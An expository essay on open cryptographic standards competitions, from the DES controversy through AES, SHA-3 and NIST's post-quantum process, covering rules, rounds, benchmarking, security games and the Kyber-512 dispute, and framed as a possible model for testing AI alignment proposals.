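# Open cryptographic competitions as a model for testing AI alignment proposals

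## Why are ciphers chosen by open competition?

In an open cryptographic competition, an organiser that wants a new cryptographic standard publishes a call for designs. Anyone may submit one, researchers spend years trying to break the entries, and the organiser picks a winner from those that remain unbroken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards that federal agencies use to protect unclassified data, has chosen several of its main algorithms this way since 1997.

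This record is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers must also judge methods that seem sound to their designers and might fail only under determined attack. How far the cryptographers' procedure could carry over to alignment depends on why it suits ciphers. The US government adopted open competition only after two decades of trouble with a more closed procedure.

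### What the algorithms do

A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block of data into an unreadable block of the same size, and the same key turns it back. A hash function uses no key and reduces a file of any length to a short string, often 256 bits, that serves as the file's fingerprint. It is secure if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint, or work back from a fingerprint to a file that produces it.

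Two people who want to use a block cipher must already share a key, so they must have met or trusted a courier. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a key in advance. Each user publishes one key and keeps a second one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in 1976, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA, a scheme named after their initials. A digital signature uses a pair of keys in the other direction. The signer uses the private key to produce a tag on a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag is genuine.

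Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. A security level of *n* bits means that the best attack takes about 2^*n* operations. For a good block cipher, the best attack is brute force, which means trying one key after another until the decrypted message makes sense. A 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible values. In 1998 a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found such a key in 56 hours. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search would take about 4.7 × 10^21 times as long. That is about 3 × 10^19 years, or roughly two billion times the age of the universe.

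Key length sets only a ceiling on the security level, because a clever attack may do better than brute force. Triple DES, which runs an older cipher three times over, can take three separate keys with 168 bits between them. Yet Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, puts its security at about 112 bits. (Miles Smid led the work on that standard at NIST.)

### Why attack stands in for proof

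Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher can't be broken faster than by trying every key. The proof would have to rule out every possible shortcut, including those no one has yet imagined, and mathematicians have no technique for doing that. For public-key schemes, a general proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The one-time pad does have an unconditional proof of security, but it needs a fresh random key as long as everything the user will ever send.

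Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme can also solve a particular mathematical problem. Such a proof assures security only if that problem is hard. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, calls a "known fact". Strictly, people know only that many capable mathematicians have looked for a fast method and have not found one. Confidence in a block cipher also rests on a record of failed attacks, with less mathematics behind it. How much confidence the record justifies depends on the skill and time that went into the attacks.

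In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist teaching in Paris, argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures everything about it except the key. A user can replace a stolen key in a minute, but replacing a captured design means re-equipping an army. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers may still keep a design secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on that secrecy. But a designer who accepts this gains little from secrecy and loses the help of outsiders who might have found a flaw.

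The other maxim is that anyone, expert or beginner, can devise an algorithm that he himself cannot break. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier states it in *Schneier's Law*, where he quotes an earlier version that Charles Babbage wrote in 1864. A designer's report that he found no weakness in his own algorithm therefore gives customers little evidence that it is secure. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the repaired version in two days.

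In that essay, Schneier worries more about weak designs that pass a short review and are usually never examined again. His *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (2015) describes a home-made scheme of this sort in OSGP, a protocol for electricity networks. Researchers who finally examined it could both read and forge its messages. A sound process therefore has to find capable attackers other than the designer and give them a reason to keep trying to break the design for years. With the first American encryption standard, the most capable attackers worked in secret.

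### DES and the agency behind it

In the late 1960s the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called, decided that the government needed one common cipher for its unclassified data. NBS had little expertise of its own, so it asked NSA to help judge candidates. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), NBS published a call for algorithms in May 1973, received few responses, and published a second call in August 1974. IBM submitted a design developed from Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel that the company had adapted to secure a British bank's cash dispensers. NBS, in consultation with NSA, judged IBM's design the best entry, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in July 1977.

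DES encrypts blocks of 64 bits under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and works on them in 16 rounds. In each round, the cipher combines one half with 48 bits drawn from the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It then shuffles the output and adds it to the other half. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, so badly chosen tables could reduce it to a set of equations that a computer could solve at once. NBS published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them.

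Diffie and Hellman led the criticism. They held that 56 bits were too few, and Hellman also distrusted NSA's hand in the design. Others charged that the agency had built a trapdoor into the cipher, a hidden weakness that only it could use. (The same suspicion had much better grounds thirty years later in the case of Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised without a competition.)

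NBS held two workshops to settle the matter. At the first, in August 1976, its officials calculated that a brute-force search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine could be built for $10 to $12 million and would take between six months and ten years to complete a full search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The second workshop, in 1977, concluded that a 48-bit key would have been unacceptable, 56 bits were acceptable and 64 would have been better. Its mathematicians, whose discussions NBS published, also listed the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" among the possible weaknesses. They could not investigate this much further because IBM declined to reveal all its design criteria, explaining that NSA had asked it not to.

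The Senate committee investigated the charges and largely cleared NSA. It found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, and had not tampered with the design. The critics could not check these findings because the full study was classified.

A fuller account came out in 2008, when the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* published large parts of a top-secret history by the NSA historian Thomas Johnson, obtained through a declassification request. According to Johnson, the agency saw that a good public cipher would protect American firms and offices from Soviet eavesdropping, whose extent it had only just discovered, but worried that the cipher might spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers whose messages it wanted to read. Its officials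 therefore asked whether a standard could resist everything short of a massive brute-force attack but still be weak enough to break with very expensive methods. They worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes while trying to persuade the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

Richard George, who had sat on one of NSA's evaluation teams, gives a different account. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying that the goal was to make the algorithm as strong as possible. The two accounts agree on the S-boxes. Johnson is the better witness on the key, because he wrote for readers with security clearances and what he reports reflects badly on the agency.

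The S-boxes were the most instructive part of the affair. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed what IBM had kept secret for twenty years. By 1974, the design team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew of a powerful general attack that had not appeared in the open literature. Academic researchers discovered it independently only in the late 1980s and called it differential cryptanalysis.

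The attacker chooses two messages with a particular difference between them and has both encrypted under the unknown key. Each round applies the same key bits to both, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The S-boxes turn a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. If the attacker can chain likely differences through nearly all the rounds, he can work out bits of the key from the pairs that follow the predicted path.

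IBM chose the tables to make such chains improbable. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs to an S-box, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to share an output difference. Each S-box that a chain passes through therefore cuts the chain's probability to a quarter or less. Other rules forced any chain to pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, so its probability is very small after a dozen rounds. The attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published against the full cipher needs about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing. That is fewer than the 7.2 × 10^16 trials of a brute-force search, but the victim must encrypt those messages, whereas a brute-force search runs on the attacker's own machines. Coppersmith considers the attack infeasible in practice.

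The structure in the S-boxes that had worried the mathematicians in 1977 was therefore at least partly a defence against an attack they had not heard of. IBM and NSA had kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. That may have been reasonable for an intelligence service, but it meant that outsiders could not distinguish a strengthened table from a sabotaged one. The critics had no way to tell that they were right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes.

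### Skipjack and the turn to an open process

The key did fail first. NBS had promised to review DES every five years, and each time the organisations that had already installed it tended to ask for its renewal. George recalled that NSA's evaluators had not expected the cipher to last so long, so nobody had provided for a longer key. In 1997 volunteers answered a public challenge from the company RSA Laboratories by recovering a DES key in 96 days, using thousands of ordinary computers. Deep Crack followed a year later and cost about $250,000, a small fraction of what even the pessimists of 1976 had estimated. NIST withdrew DES in 2005.

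The government had first proposed a secret successor. In April 1993 it announced Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, to be sold only inside a tamper-resistant device called the Clipper chip. The chip came with key escrow, which let officials with a court order recover the key and read the traffic. Academics objected that they could not examine the cipher, so the government let five outside experts study it in private. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut, but by Smid's account, few people changed their minds about the process. Manufacturers also doubted that foreign customers would buy a product whose key American officials could recover.

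In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the escrow protocol. Smid, looking back from NIST's side, wonders whether a larger community of designers would have avoided it. The panel of five seems to have been right about the cipher, Skipjack. When the government published it in 1998, cryptographers considered it a strong 80-bit algorithm, and it went out of approved use for encryption by 2015 only because 80 bits was no longer enough. But the panel's verdict made little difference. The panel could not persuade people who already distrusted the source, because its evidence was secret. The interim report containing the verdict also dealt only with the cipher, and the flaw Blaze found was in the escrow protocol.

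By the mid-1990s NIST's encryption standard, DES, was ageing and had no acceptable replacement. NIST could have left the field to industry, or extended the life of DES by endorsing the slow Triple DES. Its staff concluded that any algorithm the government designed, evaluated and proposed by itself would struggle to win acceptance. NIST also had a practical reason to look outside, since it employed only a few cryptographers, usually relied on NSA to assess the strength of algorithms, and had no budget to pay anyone else. In a contest, designers could earn the honour of having written the standard, and attackers could publish their attacks. According to Smid, it was not at all clear at the time whether that would be enough to attract good people.

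It would hardly have been enough in 1977. Few people outside government then studied ciphers seriously, and some who did felt unwelcome. That July an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers in a letter that papers at its coming symposium might need government approval under the arms-export rules, though the Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. Twenty years later universities taught the subject, and researchers met every year at conferences on making and breaking ciphers. Studying DES had helped to train them. Its full design was public, and Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, described it as the best-known and most widely used cipher of its type.

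On January 2, 1997, NIST announced that it would develop a new encryption standard based on an "unclassified, publicly disclosed" algorithm. DES had also begun with a public call, but this time outsiders would help write the requirements, and anyone could attack the entries and publish the results. Schneier, whose own team entered a cipher, described the plan in *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) as a "cryptographic demolition derby", in which entrants attack each other's designs while defending their own. Competition would give entrants a reason to look for flaws in their rivals' ciphers that they don't have when examining their own.

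NIST chose Rijndael, a block cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, from 15 candidates and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It held a second competition, for a hash function, from 2007 to 2012 and chose Keccak, now the basis of the SHA-3 standard. In 2016 NIST opened a third, for public-key encryption and signatures meant to withstand attackers with large quantum computers, and published the first resulting standards in 2024.

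## How does a competition run from call to standard?

NIST ran the AES, SHA-3 and post-quantum contests in nearly the same steps. The agency insists that the post-quantum process is not a competition, as the security firm Fox-IT notes, but it has candidates, rounds and finalists like the others. Other organisers have adapted the procedure. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein compares seven contests, from DES onwards, in *Cryptographic competitions* (2024). He has also entered ciphers of his own and organised CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that both hide a message and reveal any tampering with it.

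### Setting the rules

NIST starts by publishing draft requirements and asking the public to comment on them. For AES, it published the draft in January 1997, held a workshop in April, and issued the final call on September 12. The hash-function contest went from draft to final call between January and November 2007, and the post-quantum contest did so between August and December 2016. Outsiders can therefore dispute the criteria before NIST receives any entries.

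The final call sets minimum targets. An AES candidate had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits under keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. For the hash function, the targets in NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for a New Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2007) depend on the length of the fingerprint, *n* bits. Finding a file that produces a given fingerprint should take about 2^*n* operations. Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same fingerprint, should take about 2^(*n*/2). Collisions are easier to find because any pair will do. An attacker who hashes 2^(*n*/2) files can form about 2^(*n*−1) pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−*n*, so the attacker has a fair chance of finding a match. For a 256-bit fingerprint, the two targets are about 2^256 and 2^128 operations. Blind search can break any hash function with this much work, so NIST was in effect asking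 for designs that no other method could break faster.

NIST made one concession, for attacks that try to match the fingerprint of a particular file. For files shorter than 2^*k* bits, it asked for only *n* − *k* bits of security, so a 256-bit function could offer 216 bits for files of up to 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes. NIST had mistakenly left the same allowance out of another target, for a randomised use of the hash function, and its *Federal Register Notices* page records the correction on August 28, 2008, nine weeks before the submission deadline.

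The call also ranks the criteria for comparing candidates that meet the targets. In both the AES and SHA-3 contests, NIST ranked security first, cost (mainly speed and memory use) second, and flexibility and simplicity third, without giving them numerical weights.

### What entrants submit

A SHA-3 entry had to include a complete specification with the reasons for every important design decision. To guard against trapdoors, designers had to explain where each constant and table came from, an explanation IBM had withheld for the DES S-boxes. They also had to state how much work they expected each type of attack to take and report how well the design resisted known attacks.

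NIST encouraged designers to include an adjustable security setting, such as the number of times the function repeats its basic step. Those who did had to recommend a value and say how low it could go before they expected attacks to become practical. Analysts could then attack weakened versions first and work up to stronger ones. An attack on a version with half the repetitions gives a measure of the security margin, though it does not break the full design.

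The package contained a reference program written for clarity, one version optimised for 32-bit computers and another for 64-bit computers. It also included test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. A programmer who writes a new version can run the same inputs to check whether it computes the same function.

Entrants also signed statements listing any patents that might cover their design and agreeing that, if it won, anyone in the world could use it without paying royalties. They accepted that the government would not pay them, that they could not withdraw after the deadline, and that the government might modify the algorithm.

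NIST then checked that each package was complete and met the minimum requirements. It offered to review SHA-3 packages that arrived two months early so that submitters could repair omissions, but it allowed no amendments after the deadline. For the post-quantum contest, it received 82 algorithms and accepted 69 (NIST, 2024). Acceptance is weak evidence of security because the organiser leaves the search for attacks to later rounds.

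### Rounds, tweaks and mergers

NIST starts the first round by posting every accepted package and inviting comments. It usually holds a conference early in the round, where the designers explain their entries, and another near the end, where analysts present their findings. The first AES round ran from August 1998 to April 1999. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) counts 28 papers submitted for the closing conference and 56 sets of public comments. NIST put the comments online four days after the deadline.

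Designers may want to repair a flaw that these comments expose. The SHA-3 rules barred changes during the first round so that analysts would not be attacking a design that kept changing. Between rounds, only a candidate's own team could propose a tweak, a small change for security or speed, and it had to justify the change in writing. NIST would refuse any change large enough to require a major re-evaluation. In the AES contest, NIST considered modifications to four candidates and accepted only one for the second round, IBM's change to its cipher MARS, which was intended to help MARS fit on cheap smart cards.

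The rules have stayed much the same. NIST is now running a separate contest for additional post-quantum signatures, and its *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) require a full new package and a short document listing the changes.

Teams with similar designs may also merge. NIST's *Evaluation Criteria* (2017) encouraged post-quantum researchers to combine their efforts before submitting, to avoid duplicating work. Mergers also happen between rounds. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists Mirath, a second-round candidate formed from the first-round entries MIRA and MiRitH. A merger gives analysts one design to examine instead of two, although the combined design may need fresh study.

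At the end of each round, NIST cuts some candidates and publishes a report explaining why. Bernstein counted the candidates left after each cut in the seven contests. In the table, the numbers in brackets are months since the submission deadline. The post-quantum row uses NIST's dates, which are one month later than Bernstein's for each cut, and continues to March 2025.

| Competition | Accepted | First cut | Second cut | Third cut | Fourth cut |
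|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (block cipher) | 1 | 1 (26) | | | |
| AES (block cipher) | 15 | 5 (14) | 1 (28) | | |
| eSTREAM (stream ciphers) | 34 | 27 (11) | 16 (24) | 8 (36) | |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 51 | 14 (9) | 5 (26) | 1 (48) | |
| CAESAR (tamper-detecting ciphers) | 56 | 29 (16) | 15 (29) | 7 (48) | 6 (59) |
| Post-quantum (public-key encryption and signatures) | 69 | 26 (14) | 15 (32) | 4 chosen, 4 kept (56) | 1 more chosen (88) |
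| Lightweight (ciphers for small devices) | 56 | 32 (6) | 10 (25) | 1 (48) | |

NBS rejected the other DES submissions at the outset, so it had no field to narrow. Later organisers cut in stages because few people can do this kind of analysis, and a shorter list gives them more time for each remaining design. Directing analysts towards particular candidates can leave flaws in the others unnoticed. The organisers of eSTREAM, a European contest for ciphers that encrypt data as a continuous stream, marked 10 of their 27 second-phase candidates for special attention. Two unmarked candidates, F-FCSR and Rabbit, reached the final selection, and the organisers removed F-FCSR five months later because researchers had broken it. It isn't possible to tell from this one case whether the marking was to blame.

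Most competitions take longer than planned. NIST planned two rounds for SHA-3, the first of 12 months and the second of 12 to 15, but reserved the right to add more and ended up running three. Bernstein allowed four years of analysis for CAESAR but needed nearly five, because both designers and attackers kept asking for more time. The additional signature contest may also overrun. NIST cut 40 proposals to 14 by October 2024 and to 9 in May 2026, and one of the nine teams has since withdrawn its scheme, HAWK. Four of the remaining schemes are multivariate, meaning they belong to the same mathematical family. The discussion thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that it is unlikely to standardise any of these four without a further round.

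### Measuring speed with shared software

Speed matters in these contests because a slow algorithm may go unused, and because several candidates usually reach the end unbroken. But during the AES contest, researchers disagreed about how fast the candidates were. Biham, a co-designer of the candidate Serpent, reported that Rijndael needed 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium. Schneier's Twofish team reported 320 on the same type of processor. In NIST's tests on a Pentium Pro, CRYPTON came first, with 669 cycles to Rijndael's 809. Schneier's team found the reverse order, measuring 291 cycles for Rijndael and 345 for CRYPTON.

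Bernstein's simplest explanation is that the testers used different programs. A skilled programmer can make the same cipher run several times faster, and few entrants had equally skilled help for every type of processor. He argues that a contest should count only the fastest program available for each design, because widely used software also chooses the fastest. The encryption library OpenSSL contains 26 versions of AES and picks one to suit the machine. Averaging the speeds of all the programs would also give people a reason to write slow versions of their rivals' designs.

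Comparing designs this way requires a common test that anyone can run. Christophe De Cannière wrote one for eSTREAM, and its quick feedback led entrants to improve their programs. In 2008 Bernstein and Tanja Lange started eBACS, a public benchmarking project for many kinds of cryptography. Its toolkit, SUPERCOP, defines a standard way to call each kind of function. Contributors write programs that follow this standard, and volunteers run every program on their own computers and publish the timings. By late 2009 the project had collected 180 programs for 66 hash functions, and it became the main source of software speeds for the SHA-3 contest. CAESAR and NIST's post-quantum and lightweight contests later required entries in SUPERCOP's format.

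Shared software also makes tweaks easier to assess. In the AES contest, NIST resisted requests to consider a different number of cipher rounds for a candidate, partly because the speed measurements would have to be estimated or redone. With a public toolkit, anyone can change the number of rounds and rerun the test. SUPERCOP covers only processors large enough to run Linux, so other projects measure performance on small controllers and purpose-built chips.

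### Who decides

Outsiders can read nearly all the evidence, but they don't vote on the outcome. At the end of the first AES round, a team of NIST employees met several times over two months and agreed on five finalists. Nechvatal and colleagues report that the team considered a thorough numerical ranking and judged it impossible. Researchers had reported some ciphers broken, while nobody had commented on the security of others. The team therefore first eliminated ciphers on security grounds, then compared the rest on the other criteria. It could not tell from the public record whether a cipher that drew no comments was strong or whether nobody had tried to attack it.

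NIST kept the same division for its later contests. A panel of NIST employees weighs the public comments, papers and conference talks alongside NIST's own analysis, which it promises to publish. Under the SHA-3 call, NIST alone would decide whether a tweak was small enough, whether to extend a round and which candidate won. It could also, after consulting the designers, choose a different security setting from the one they recommended, or it could end the contest without a winner. Outsiders learn why a candidate was eliminated only when NIST announces the decision.

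For CAESAR, Bernstein gave the decision to a committee of 17 cryptographers from universities, companies and one government agency, and served as its non-voting secretary. Members had to base their selections on published analyses but did not have to publish their own, and entrants could not lobby them in private. Experts often suspect that an unbroken design has a dangerous structure long before anyone can turn the suspicion into an attack. Bernstein wanted the committee to use such judgements, and thought that good people would refuse to join if they had to defend each one in public. Outsiders can't check these judgements, and he concedes that he cannot prove this method more reliable than taking the fastest unbroken candidate.

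### One winner or several

NIST wanted a single family of functions for SHA-3 so that products would work together, since two computers can compare fingerprints only if both compute the same function. NIST saw no need for an additional backup because the older SHA-2 functions would remain in the standard. If SHA-3 later proved to have a flaw that a modification could not fix, NIST expected to reconsider the other finalists.

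Other contests end with a portfolio of several winners, partly because users' needs differ. The eSTREAM organisers asked for some ciphers that run fast in software and others that fit on small chips. The CAESAR committee chose two ciphers each for small devices, high speed, and extra protection against user mistakes.

The post-quantum contest needed at least two winners, because encryption and signatures are separate tasks. NIST also wanted backups, because public-key schemes rest on a small number of mathematical problems, and Fox-IT points out that a new mathematical insight could weaken one of them without warning. Three of the four schemes NIST chose in 2022 depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The fourth, the signature scheme SPHINCS+, depends only on hash functions. In March 2025 NIST added HQC, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting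 codes, as a backup to the lattice scheme Kyber.

A portfolio of winners makes it more likely that at least one fails but less likely that all do. If two designs each have a 2% chance of eventually being broken, and the breaks are independent, there is just under a 4% chance that at least one fails and a 0.04% chance that both do. Choosing designs based on different mathematics helps keep the breaks independent, since one discovery could defeat two lattice schemes together. Even then, a second winner helps only users who can switch to it in time or who already use both at once, while everyone else bears the full risk of the design they chose.

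### From winner to standard

To turn the winning design into a standard, NIST has to write a specification exact enough for independent manufacturers to build compatible products, publish it as a draft, take comments and revise it. NIST announced Rijndael as the winner on October 2, 2000, published the draft in February 2001 for 90 days of comment, and issued the final AES standard on November 26 that year.

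The post-quantum drafts took longer. NIST chose its first four schemes in July 2022 and published drafts for three of them in August 2023. It accepted comments until November 22, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*, and issued the final standards in August 2024. This was still within the plan Chen of NIST had presented before the deadline, which called for three to five years of analysis and drafts two years later. The fourth scheme, Falcon, fell behind. Perlner's 2025 talk *FIPS 206 Status Update* described its draft as basically written but awaiting approval.

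Perlner also listed planned changes to the submitted version of Falcon. A standard can therefore differ from the design that researchers spent years attacking. They have only the comment period on the draft, which lasted three months in the AES and post-quantum cases, to examine the differences before the standard becomes final.

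## What counts as a break, and who looks for one?

During a round, analysts announce attacks on candidates, and the designers often dispute them. The two sides can usually settle these disputes because the organiser has fixed in advance what an attacker must achieve and how much computation the attack may use.

### The goal as a game

Cryptographers write a security goal as a game between an attacker and the system. For general-purpose public-key encryption, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* sets a goal called IND-CCA2, short for indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The game runs like this:

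1. The system generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker submits ciphertexts (encrypted messages) of his choice, and the system decrypts them.
3. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. The system tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, of anything except that one ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which of his two messages the system encrypted.

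Blind guessing succeeds half the time. If the attacker guesses right with probability *p*, the attacker's advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The scheme fails if a feasible attack achieves more than a negligible advantage.

This is a demanding standard, since the attacker can win without recovering the key or reading a whole message. A scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails immediately, because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results. Giving the attacker decryptions is reasonable because a server that reacts differently to well-formed and garbled messages reveals some of the same information. Daniel Bleichenbacher used such reactions to break an older RSA standard. NIST lets analysts assume up to 2^64 decryptions. In the corresponding game for signatures,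 the attacker sees signatures on up to 2^64 messages of his choosing and wins by forging a signature on a new message.

Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) lists attacks on the 69 first-round post-quantum submissions. Whether some of these attacks count as breaks depends on the exact wording of the security goal. Three researchers attacked the encryption scheme Giophantus with an advantage of about 90%, meaning they guessed right about 95% of the time. This counted as a break even though they never recovered a key. Bernstein and three colleagues broke another scheme, HILA5, with fewer than 6,000 decryption requests. A fast attack of the same type on LEDAkem did not count as a break, because LEDAkem's designers had claimed security only against attackers who get no decryptions. NIST's call allowed that weaker goal for keys that a user discards after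 one exchange.

The game also leaves out some real attacks. An attacker who times the computer while it decrypts, or measures its power use, learns information that is not available in the game. NIST listed resistance to such side-channel attacks as a desirable property, separate from the security definition.

### The price of a break

An attacker with unlimited time could win any of these games by trying every key, so the definition also needs a minimum amount of computation. In the post-quantum call, an attack on even the weakest permitted parameter set had to require at least as much computation as searching for an AES-128 key. NIST estimated that this search would take about 2^143 gates (elementary logic operations), or 2^15 gates for each of the 2^128 keys.

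Some attacks need little computation but seldom succeed. Bernstein handles these by dividing the computation by the probability of success. Daniel Apon and three co-authors found an attack on LEDAcrypt, a merged candidate that included LEDAkem. The attack took about as much computation as 2^49 AES encryptions and recovered roughly one key in 2^48. The ratio is about 2^97, far below the 2^256 the designers had claimed for that parameter set.

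Many attacks need no such estimates. Bernstein counts 21 submissions as broken by the end of the first round, and for at least 13 of them the attackers had run the attack. One attack on a scheme called CFPKM ran faster than the designers' own program did for legitimate users. Anyone can check a published attack without trusting the attacker or following the mathematics, by generating a fresh key with the program from the candidate's package and seeing whether the attack recovers it.

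### Attacks that fall short

Researchers rarely find an attack this complete on a good cipher, so they work on weakened versions. AES-128 applies the same round function 10 times, and many papers describe attacks on a version with 7 rounds. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, starts from one such attack, which requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses, all under one key. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years. Such an attack threatens nobody, but it shows how many rounds present techniques can reach and gives later researchers something to extend.

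The gap between that point and the full cipher is the security margin. Bernstein estimates that 8 rounds of Rijndael or 12 rounds of its rival Serpent would be enough for 128 bits of security against the attacks now known. Rijndael has 10 rounds, 1.25 times as many as it seems to need, and Serpent has 32, about 2.7 times as many. Analysts can disagree about the minimum. During the AES contest, Biham proposed 8 rounds for Rijndael but 17 for Serpent, which he had helped to design.

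An attack on a full design can also beat the designers' security claim but still be infeasible to carry out. Researchers have reported a 2^217-operation attack on the largest SHA-256 versions of SPHINCS+. Those versions were meant to be as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key, so they miss their target, but nobody will ever perform 2^217 operations. Cryptographers still take such results seriously because attacks tend to improve.

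Most public-key schemes have no rounds to remove, so analysts attack smaller parameter sets. The security margin is less dependable for these schemes, because a new mathematical idea can break every size at once. After researchers broke the candidate SIKE in 2022, a refined version of the attack recovered a key for the largest parameter set in 11 seconds.

### The dispute over Kyber-512

AES works well as a yardstick if the attack needs the same resources as a key search, which uses very little memory. The best attacks on lattice schemes use sieving, which stores an enormous list of lattice vectors and repeatedly combines pairs of them to produce shorter ones. A plain gate count assumes that each fetch from that memory takes almost no resources, which is not true of any real machine.

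This mattered for Kyber-512, the smallest version of the encryption scheme that NIST selected in 2022. Its designers had estimated that an attack would take 2^151 gates, but conceded that the true figure might be up to 16 bits lower or 14 bits higher. In April 2022 MATZOV, an Israeli military encryption unit, published an improved attack estimated to take 2^137 gates. By that estimate, Kyber-512 was 6 bits below the minimum.

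Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, announced that NIST still planned to standardise Kyber-512, because a realistic account of memory would bring its estimated security back above the minimum. His colleague Perlner explained the reasoning a week later. Two rival lattice teams had estimated that memory access adds roughly 20 to 40 bits, and Kyber-512 needed only 6 to reach the minimum. If every uncertainty in the designers' analysis favoured the attacker and removed another 16 bits, memory access would have to add 22. That is slightly more than the low estimate, but Perlner thought it unlikely that so many uncertainties would all favour the attacker.

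On the cr.yp.to blog (2023), Bernstein accused NIST of multiplying an attack's computation and memory work when it should have added them. Suppose that each step of an attack takes 1,000 bit operations and one memory fetch, which is as much work as a million bit operations. The step then takes the equivalent of 1,001,000 bit operations, about a thousand times the computation alone, so memory adds about 10 bits to the security estimate. Multiplying 1,000 by a million makes it look like about 20. Bernstein agrees that estimates should count memory access, and he recalls in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* that he had objected to ignoring it before the call for submissions came out. But he complains that NIST replaced a bad measure with an undefined one after the attacks had improved.

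Others thought the argument was beside the point. In Moody's thread, John Mattsson wrote that a shortfall of a few bits would not matter in practice, while the next size up would slow connections by adding several hundred bytes to the messages. In *Kyber security level?*, the discussion begun by Bernstein (2023), Mike Ounsworth considered it more important that the scheme was useful than that everyone agreed on its bit count. NIST kept Kyber-512 in the standard. Bernstein (2024) has since written that a new optimisation by Zhao, Ding and Yang makes the memory overhead "practically disappear".

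Nobody has shown an attack on Kyber-512 that any existing computer could complete, so the dispute matters more for the fairness of the contest than for security today. Bernstein notes that NIST discarded a larger parameter set of the rival scheme NTRU, which he finds inconsistent with its treatment of Kyber-512. The call for submissions let NIST choose how to measure the resources an attack needs, so NIST broke no rule. But an organiser who can choose the measure after seeing the attacks can also choose, in close cases, which candidates count as broken.

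### Why people attack, and why too few do

The unpaid analysts work for publications and reputation, and breaking a prominent candidate brings both. An attack on a reduced version is also publishable, so analysts can get credit even when the full design remains unbroken. If such partial attacks weren't published, there would be little public record of years of failed attempts to break the full design.

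Rivalry also motivates attacks, since many attackers are designers themselves. Léo Ducas, a member of the HAWK signature team, earlier co-wrote an attack on the candidate DRS. Lorenz Panny broke two first-round submissions, Guess Again and RVB, and NIST now lists him as a designer of the signature scheme SQIsign. NIST also lists Luciano Maino, who helped break SIKE, a scheme based on mathematics related to SQIsign's. The organiser's staff attack candidates too. Perlner, Moody and a colleague could recover a working private key for the candidate pqsigRM in seconds. Cash prizes are less common, though Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* mentions $50,000 for breaking SIKE.

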